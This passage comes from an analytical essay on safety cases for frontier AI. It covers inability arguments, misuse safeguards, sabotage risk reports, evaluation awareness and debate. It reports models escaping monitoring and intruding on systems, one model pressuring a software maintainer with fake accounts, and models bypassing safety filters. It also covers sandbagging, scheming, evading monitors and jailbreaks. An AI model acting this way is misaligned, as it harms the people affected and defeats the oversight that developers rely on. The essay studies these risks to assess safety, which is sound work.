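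The same report shows how much judgement goes into setting an alarm. On a set of machine-learning research problems, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. This did not set off the alarm, because Google DeepMind had set the alarm level above human performance. The company reasoned that the problems were especially easy for AI because they were short and needed little background knowledge. That is a fair reason, but a reviewer would want to know whether the company chose the level before it saw the scores.

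Any such margin relies on fairly smooth progress. If one new training method can add 40 points in a month, a 30-point margin gives no warning. A developer that sets very low thresholds will also spend time and money on precautions for models that do not need them.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Google DeepMind has applied the inability argument to a harm that involves no human attacker. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests and a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assumes that the model is misaligned and already at work inside the company, and argues that the model still could not cause severe harm.

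The researchers considered three routes, in which the model would sabotage code, research or people's decisions. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument has two branches:

- What the harm requires: a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use the relevant details of the setting in which the model runs.
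- What the model lacks: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have that level of stealth, or it does not have enough situational awareness.

If both abilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one is safe. The case could therefore still hold even if one of the two sets of tests turned out to be worthless.

The branch about requirements relies on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They listed several reasons this argument could fail. A model can work faster than people and has more opportunities to do damage. It might write code too advanced for a reviewer to follow, in which case it would hardly need stealth. The company might also watch its models less closely than its staff, to save money or because the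 models produce too much code to check.

This branch is also a claim about every possible route to harm, so one route that requires neither ability would refute it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls an argument of this form surprising because it does not prove the point for all routes. The paper's own example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, addresses each route separately and adds controls for them. This makes the case longer, but an overlooked route is then visible as a gap in the list.

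The evidence for the branch about the model comes from 16 tests. Five measure stealth by giving the model a goal that it must reach without arousing an overseer's suspicion. The other eleven measure situational awareness, and many check whether the model notices that its surroundings limit what it can do and then changes those surroundings. The testers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro software to help it reason and plan, and let it attempt each test 50 times.

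*Gemini 2.5* reports that the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. On its best two stealth tests it succeeded in about 44% and 35% of attempts, which was similar to human performance. It never succeeded on eight of the awareness tests, and its highest success rate on the other three was 42%. The awareness results are therefore the main evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. It is hard to argue that a model lacks stealth when it matches people at some forms of concealment, especially as Phuong and colleagues warned that they had few human scores for comparison and that those varied widely.

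They also conceded that the tests might be too hard or too specific, and that poor elicitation or sandbagging might explain the failures. Outside reviewers later judged that the scores only weakly supported claims about real deployment. Still, the case is a useful model for other developers because its account of what the harm requires is precise enough for others to challenge.

Phuong and colleagues expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The current version of the framework has a "tracked capability level" for the two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that such levels concern harm that is significant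 but not severe. A model that reaches one triggers a risk assessment and proportionate precautions.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Inferring real danger from test scores is especially uncertain in biology, because making a weapon takes manual skill as well as knowledge. Even if a model explains a procedure perfectly, the person following it may contaminate every sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference directly with a randomized trial in a physical laboratory.

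They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

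Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, the trial's main measure (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

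These numbers support the limited inability claim that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent virologists within eight weeks. They also suggest that the danger was somewhat lower than written tests had indicated, since the same kinds of model outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better.

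The trial does not show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the main measure, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The results are even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers about genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised models make far fewer such errors. Novices may also have become better at using AI since they took the trial's four-hour training course. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so success in the trial would not have shown that they could make a virus by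 themselves. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer could cite the trial as a baseline and as a template for new experiments, but it would need to repeat the experiment with its own model before drawing conclusions about that model.

### When the capability outgrows the claim

In 2026 two leading developers had to give up claims that their models lacked a dangerous capability in weapons or cyberattack. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

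For such a model, Anthropic has to rely on safeguards against known weapons, and its claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability covers only novel ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 but admitted to "some uncertainty" about the one on novel weapons.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the determination depends mostly on trials in which experts and non-experts worked with the model, and the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-quality ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Human trials are closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test is, but they are slow and hard to repeat for every new model, and their results depend on how well the participants use the model. Anthropic had last added an automated test for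 this threshold in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

The OpenAI model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July had been running without the company's monitoring. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Its staff had in effect relied on an inability argument that they had not tested well enough.

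A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had formally assessed its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as below that level. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

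OpenAI was right to act at this point, because an inability argument fails once the developer can no longer rule the capability out, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including training and testing.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. A perfect score shows little about how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.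 Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

The two announcements came only 25 days apart, whereas Phuong and colleagues expected their case to hold for four months. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to carry out such attacks, so it based its decision to release the model on the strength of its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the new safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

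## Arguing that a capable model is safe

Once testers can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the developer has to argue that nobody will use the model to cause a catastrophe and that the model will not cause one on its own. For misuse, Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies at this point on measures that keep attackers from exploiting the model's abilities. For misalignment, the developer needs evidence about the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice.

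### Measuring the effort that misuse takes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the misuse argument for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice carry out a large-scale attack. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (methods of getting round the safeguards), buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice, and retrains its models against new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

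To test how well the safeguards work, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attack, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how long each team member spends and scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as good as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

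Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check. The developer then adds that time to a red-teamer's score for each ban. If a replacement account takes 20 hours and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 60 hours.

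These curves understate the danger if the red team is less determined than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of evading safeguards, tell them how the system works, and pay them large sums for success. Red-teamers should own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer a result that lets the product launch. Apart from routine patches, the developer should not train the safeguards on the red team's requests, because the safeguards might then stop the red team but fail against other attackers.

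### From effort to expected deaths

The developer now needs a model of the attackers: how many people try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers invest.

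In the calculation, safeguards count as time the attacker loses. If an attacker spends three months getting around the safeguards and one month on the work itself, their chance of success after those four months is the same as that of someone who has spent one month with a model without safeguards.

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty people a year attempt an attack, each successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, and the safeguards make every attempt take four times as long.

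| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 4 months | 6 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 16 months | 2 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 26 | 500 | 110 |

Without any AI, attackers would kill 26 people a year on average. The model would add 474 deaths a year without safeguards and 84 with them. If the acceptance criterion allows up to 100 added deaths a year, the developer may release the model with safeguards.

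The margin is thin, however. With 25 attempts a year instead of 20, the safeguarded model would add 105 deaths and fail, and nobody can estimate the number of attempts to within five. The method also assumes that this number is fixed, but the assistant could raise it by making an attack look feasible to people who would never have tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can correct for this by choosing pessimistic values. They call the result a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" and still prefer it to having no model.

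That preference seems right. A red-team result such as "40 hours per answer" isn't enough for a board to decide whether to release a model, while the calculation at least shows which guesses the decision depends on. However, a developer that always uses pessimistic values will raise false alarms and restrict safe products.

### When a safeguard fails after release

Among sudden failures, developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a simple method that makes the model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. In the invented example, publishing one would raise the added deaths from 84 a year to 474, though not immediately, because attackers would still have to complete the other steps of an attack.

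Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure using example values they chose. Risk crossed the threshold about three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer in their example keeps a red team working after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. The argument does not work for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, which they leave to future research.

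Filters that make a model safer can also block harmless work. In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations, has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's hacking skills, and that the filters will continue to block some harmless work.

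Two supporting claims in the example case are weaker than the calculation. The first is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. This would not satisfy a reviewer worried about the theft of model weights. The second is that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by noting that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The misuse case therefore depends on a claim about the model's dispositions, and later models have made that claim harder to defend.

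### How Anthropic argues about sabotage

Claude models now help build their successors. Anthropic uses them to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models. This work gives a misaligned model many opportunities for sabotage, and Anthropic has published a series of reports on that risk since October 2025.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The full report (Anthropic, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 on evidence up to 20 August. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, because Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold for automated research, but the company used the pilot to practise for obligations it expected to have later. An internal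 team and METR both reviewed the full report.

Later reports argue in a similar way, and the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the most elaborate version. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. It begins with eight routes to harm, which fall into four pairs:

- The model does poor work on safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by undermining particular projects.
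- It helps a future misaligned model, by hiding a back door in code or by poisoning training data.
- It escapes control, by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed on the company's own.
- It does damage elsewhere, by undermining research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

On the model's dispositions, Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it might have missed. It divides the second kind by whether the model would misbehave in most situations or only in particular ones.

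| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? | Why it should not lead to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have seen examples | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably stop it |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop it |
| Unknown, severe, in particular situations | Harder to rule out, because it shows itself rarely | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably stop it |

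The known kind of misbehaviour is no longer hypothetical for any developer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Anthropic argues in its defence that the misbehaviour it has seen in its own models came from trying too hard to finish a task, not from a hidden plan.

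Anthropic's argument about severe misalignment in most situations depends almost entirely on the claim that it is "very unlikely". The company gives four reasons for this claim. Earlier models with similar training were not misaligned in this way. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the models misbehaved in crude ways that were easy to notice. The current models' training gave little reason for such misalignment to develop without visible signs. The company's alignment assessment also did not find it.

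The record of earlier models and the alignment assessment count as evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed a misaligned model. If a model could plan and act against the company without leaving a trace, both would look clean whether or not it was misaligned. This is why the August report's first claim is that the models it covers are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to defeat the checks on their own behaviour. Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, put a similar claim third. The new order is better because readers can see at once what the rest of the argument depends on.

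Some evidence suggests that the first claim is getting weaker. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would have little opportunity for sabotage. Like other developers, it confines models to restricted environments and monitors much of their work, so a model that needed many attempts would probably be caught before doing lasting damage.

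Anthropic makes two remaining claims. The first is that its list of routes is sufficient, which rests on careful people having tried to think of others. The second is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because a hidden back door is difficult to build and few people would want one. This only briefly addresses the threat of an insider who trains a model to serve him. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

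### From "very low" to "low"

Each report ends with a verbal rating of the risk, and the rating has risen:

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
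| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had taken misaligned actions in pursuit of hard tasks. In June, Anthropic published "low" in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, then corrected it to "very low" to match the body.

Events in July changed the assessment. During a cybersecurity test run by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes three further incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In all four cases,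 the models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The September system card rates the risk "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these incidents. A safety case should respond to evidence in this way. The new rating also means the earlier ones were too confident, because Mythos 5 had the same dispositions in June, when its risk was rated "very low".

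The rating for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, stayed at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating but complains about how Anthropic reaches such judgements. He says the company collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

### Models that suspect a test

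A model may behave well in a test because training has improved it, or because it has detected that it is being tested. The second possibility could make the test weaker evidence of safety. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no serious misbehaviour. If the scenarios are a fair sample of real use, the true rate of serious misbehaviour is very probably below 0.3%. But suppose the model identified 900 of them as possible tests, and might act differently when it does not. Only the other 100 scenarios then show how it behaves when it does not detect a test, and a clean record in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Those 100 may also have looked less like tests because they contained no temptation to misbehave.

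The calculation assumes the worst about the other 900. A model that mentions that it might be in a test may not have concluded that it is in one, and it may behave the same whether or not it has. If it also suspects a test during much of its ordinary work, tests and real use are more alike than the example suggests.

Anthropic uses a narrower measure than whether a model suspects it is being tested. Its researchers use tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company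 gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it improves or worsens it.

Researchers could measure how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour by suppressing its internal signals of that awareness and running the same scenarios again. If misbehaviour rose only from 1% to 1.2%, the original results would still be good evidence of how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it, but if it rose to 10%, they would be weak evidence. Suppressing a signal can also disturb the model in other ways, so a rise would need further investigation. Even so, some estimate of the effect would be far more useful than a count of suspicious transcripts.

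Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test as a simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

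Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model thought that nothing was real. The July incident supports this recommendation, since a model that wrongly believes its victims are simulated can still hurt them. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence of safety, because a model with bad intentions would also have a reason to behave well.

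One way developers respond to the problem is to ask the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic does this in its constitution, the document that sets out the character it wants Claude to have. If a model fully learned to behave this way, the problem would disappear, but the developer could not confirm that the model had learned it by running more tests that the model recognises.

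Evidence from real work is more convincing because it comes from the setting that the safety case is about. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. However, monitors can fail to recognise some misbehaviour, and this evidence is available only after people have begun to use the model.

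The August risk report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. The rising figures since then suggest that the warning was fair. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Until someone settles that question, better behaviour in tests only partly supports a "low" rating.

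### Training a model to be honest through debate

A developer would need less evidence from tests if it had good reason to believe that training produces an honest model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and other researchers at AISI set out what such an argument would require. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent is capable of sabotaging this research by reporting false results, so the safety case has to show that it will not do so.

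In a debate, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it before a human judge. The judge does not have to understand the whole answer, because the debaters break it into smaller claims until they reach a disagreement that a person can check. Suppose the first system reports that a new filter catches 99% of dangerous requests, and its opponent replies that the test left out the hardest requests. To check that objection, the judge only has to look at the list of requests used in the test.

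Training rewards the winner. The hope is that a lie always leaves a flaw for the opponent to expose, so that the best way to win is to be honest. Four claims connect this hope to safety:

| Claim | What would make it true | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate. | Training explores enough possible moves to find the winning ones. | Whether a model can hold back and avoid the moves that training would reward |
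| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest. | Honest debaters beat dishonest ones, and judges' mistakes do not favour lies. | Whether this holds for real models, human judges and difficult questions |
| The agent stays honest in use. | Training continues after deployment. | Whether it corrects a change in behaviour quickly enough |
| The setting tolerates some errors. | No small number of false answers can cause a catastrophe. | Which kinds of research work meet this condition |

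The inference from winning a debate to being honest has some mathematical support. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023), designed debates in which an honest side with a modest amount of computation can beat a dishonest side with vastly more. The proofs assume idealised debaters, and a trained model may not play the best strategy.

The obfuscated arguments problem threatens the same step. A dishonest debater could present a 1,000-step argument containing one false step that neither side can identify. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge an error. A judge who accepts every unrefuted argument will therefore reward dishonest debaters, but rejecting every long argument would also punish honest ones, since many true conclusions need long arguments.

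Training can also fail because it strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. A model could keep a dishonest habit by deliberately avoiding the behaviour that would lead training to remove it. The sketch therefore requires guarantees about exploration, and nobody yet knows how to provide them for a frontier model.

Even successful training would leave some false answers, so the fourth claim matters as much as the others. An agent that answers 10,000 research questions with a 1% error rate gives 100 wrong answers. If these errors fall at random and each decision draws on dozens of answers, they will probably do little damage. But an agent with bad intentions could put all 100 where they matter most, for example in the experiments used to judge whether the next model is safe. Because a low average error rate doesn't prevent this, the developer has to arrange the work so that no irreversible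 decision depends on only a few experiments.

Requiring training to continue after release partly addresses the problem of test awareness. A model that behaved well until release and then began to lie would still lose debates and be corrected, so there would be no point after which it could lie without consequence. This protection depends on judges catching the lies, and on the lies being small enough to correct afterwards.

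No developer could use the sketch as a finished case today, but it is useful because it turns a vague hope about honest AI into claims that researchers can prove, test or refute one at a time. Anthropic's reports, by contrast, describe real models in real use but rely heavily on the company's ability to notice deception.

### Relying on the judgement of AI systems

Both approaches are largely arguments from trustworthiness, although Anthropic also argues from inability when it claims in its reports that models cannot act covertly. The remaining category in the early scheme for safety cases was deference to AI advisers, which becomes attractive when the work is too long or too difficult for people to check.

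Claude models already help to assess new Claude models, and both the August *Risk Report* and the September system card include Claude's own review of the assessment. Human staff still make the decision. A true deference argument would base the decision on the AI system's verdict, and the developer would have to justify that by showing that the system is both competent and honest.

Competence is the easier of the two to show. A developer could ask the adviser and a group of human experts to predict how past models would behave, and compare their answers with what happened. If the adviser was right on 170 of 200 questions and the experts on 150, the developer would have some reason to prefer the adviser's opinion on similar questions.

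Honesty is harder to establish, because an adviser could answer all the historical questions truthfully and still lie about the one model it wanted released. When a model reviews a report on its own safety, a favourable verdict provides almost no evidence of safety, since an aligned model and a deceptive one would both be likely to give it. An unfavourable verdict, or a specific error that people can check, is much more useful. Claude's reviews are therefore worth publishing for the faults they find, but a developer should give little weight to any approval they contain.

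Debate might help, because it rewards a second system for exposing the adviser's lies. A developer could also choose an older adviser model that is too weak to deceive the developer's staff, but it may also be too weak to understand the newer model. Choosing an adviser from another company avoids an obvious conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In the simulations after the July incident, models from several companies produced similar invalid excuses for attacking people.

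## Judging how strong the argument is

A safety case can contain good evidence and still fail because one step in the reasoning doesn't follow or because many small doubts add up to a large one. To check for these problems, a reviewer examines each inference, lists the reasons for doubt, builds the strongest argument that the system is unsafe, and states the doubt that remains. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed one of the most developed methods for doing this, based on their experience with safety-critical software.

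In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. They invented an example claim that a company would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the company takes the model offline within one day of the case failing.

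### Checking each inference

The times for the three steps, one, five and one, add up to a total of seven only if no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore added this condition to the argument as a side-claim, an extra premise that makes the inference deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. The reviewer can then ask a narrow question, such as whether a team that detects an attack on Friday night would hand it over before Monday.

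If the writer divides a claim by listing hazards, the side-claim is that the list is complete. Anthropic's claim that its list of sabotage routes is sufficient works as such a side-claim.

Using evidence also requires an inference from what somebody measured to what the case must establish. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate this with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to support armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures came only from surviving planes. Planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back, so the engines needed the armour. An AI developer faces the same gap between "the model failed this test 50 times" and "attackers could not get the model to do this".

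Good evidence must also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this, which dates from wartime codebreaking, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a model is honest, and an honest model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence only to about 81%. If a deceptive model would pass only 10% of the time, the same result raises it to about 98%.

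A second test much like the first adds little evidence, because its result is predictable from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for a different kind of evidence. After a series of behavioural tests, a developer would usually learn more by examining the model's internal states than by running the tests again.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues classify defeaters, the specific reasons for doubt, by their target. For the shutdown claim, they might look like this:

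| Type | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The company took three weeks to withdraw a model last year. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Nobody recorded when the shutdown drill began. |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence | Staff followed the procedure in a drill but might not when a shutdown would cost the company money. |

An unresolved defeater leaves its target unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that target, up to the top of the case. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept openly. If the defeater is mistaken, the reviewer records why, so that later reviewers don't have to repeat the work.

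Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for finding defeaters in safety cases about cyberattacks. One item is circular reasoning, as when a developer cites a test whose design assumes that models lack the ability in question. Another is a shift in meaning, as when "uplift" has a stricter sense in the main claim than in the claims that support it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the doubts found in published cases from other fields, though its usefulness to reviewers is still untested.

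People are also better at finding faults in an argument they did not write. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the writers first attack their own case, partly by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Staff from elsewhere in the company should challenge it next, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it could launch a missile by accident. They compare the writers to a defence lawyer and the challengers to a prosecutor, whose opposite biases should largely cancel out. This slightly overstates the balance between the two sides, since the developer controls most of the evidence and usually has far more staff than the challengers.

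Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold, over up to five rounds. The estimates for seven of the template's eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The estimate for the eighth, that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning, was only 19%. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus. Its answers also varied little between runs, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because copies of one model share its errors.

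A counter-case is a full argument that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write it, and that team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Against the shutdown claim, the team could argue that victims often keep serious attacks secret, so the company would learn of a new type of attack weeks late and then have a commercial reason to wait for more proof. The shutdown claim should not stand until its writers can answer this.

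A team working in complete isolation may attack an argument the developer never made. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose starting from the original case and reversing it, so that each doubt the developer says it has resolved becomes a claim for the team to defend. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* used both defeaters and counter-cases.

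### When is the case good enough?

Assurance 2.0 requires what philosophers call indefeasible confidence. Reviewers must have considered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Known doubts can remain if someone has examined them and judged them too small to matter. Writers and reviewers can stop once the argument meets this standard.

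Small doubts still need to be counted because they can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of software checks that an automatic tool cannot settle, so a person has to review them. Ten such checks might be acceptable, but a hundred might not, because human reviewers make mistakes.

The standard is very demanding for AI because it assumes a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Engineers need that understanding because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To show by tests alone that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for around 115,000 years. They avoid this by having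 good reason, before the tests, to believe that the design contains few or no critical faults.

Nobody understands a frontier model that well. A developer might meet the standard for a narrow claim, such as the claim that a weak model cannot carry out a long cyberattack, but no developer can yet meet it for the claim that a highly capable model has no dangerous goals.

Unforeseen harms also make an argument's strength hard to judge. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each remaining doubt, and Barrett and colleagues point out that this is hardly possible when the doubt is whether monitoring would detect a new type of attack. They suggest arguing instead that the surrounding systems could withstand and recover from an attack. That seems the right direction, but much of the evidence would have to come from banks, power companies and others the developer doesn't control.

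### How small doubts add up

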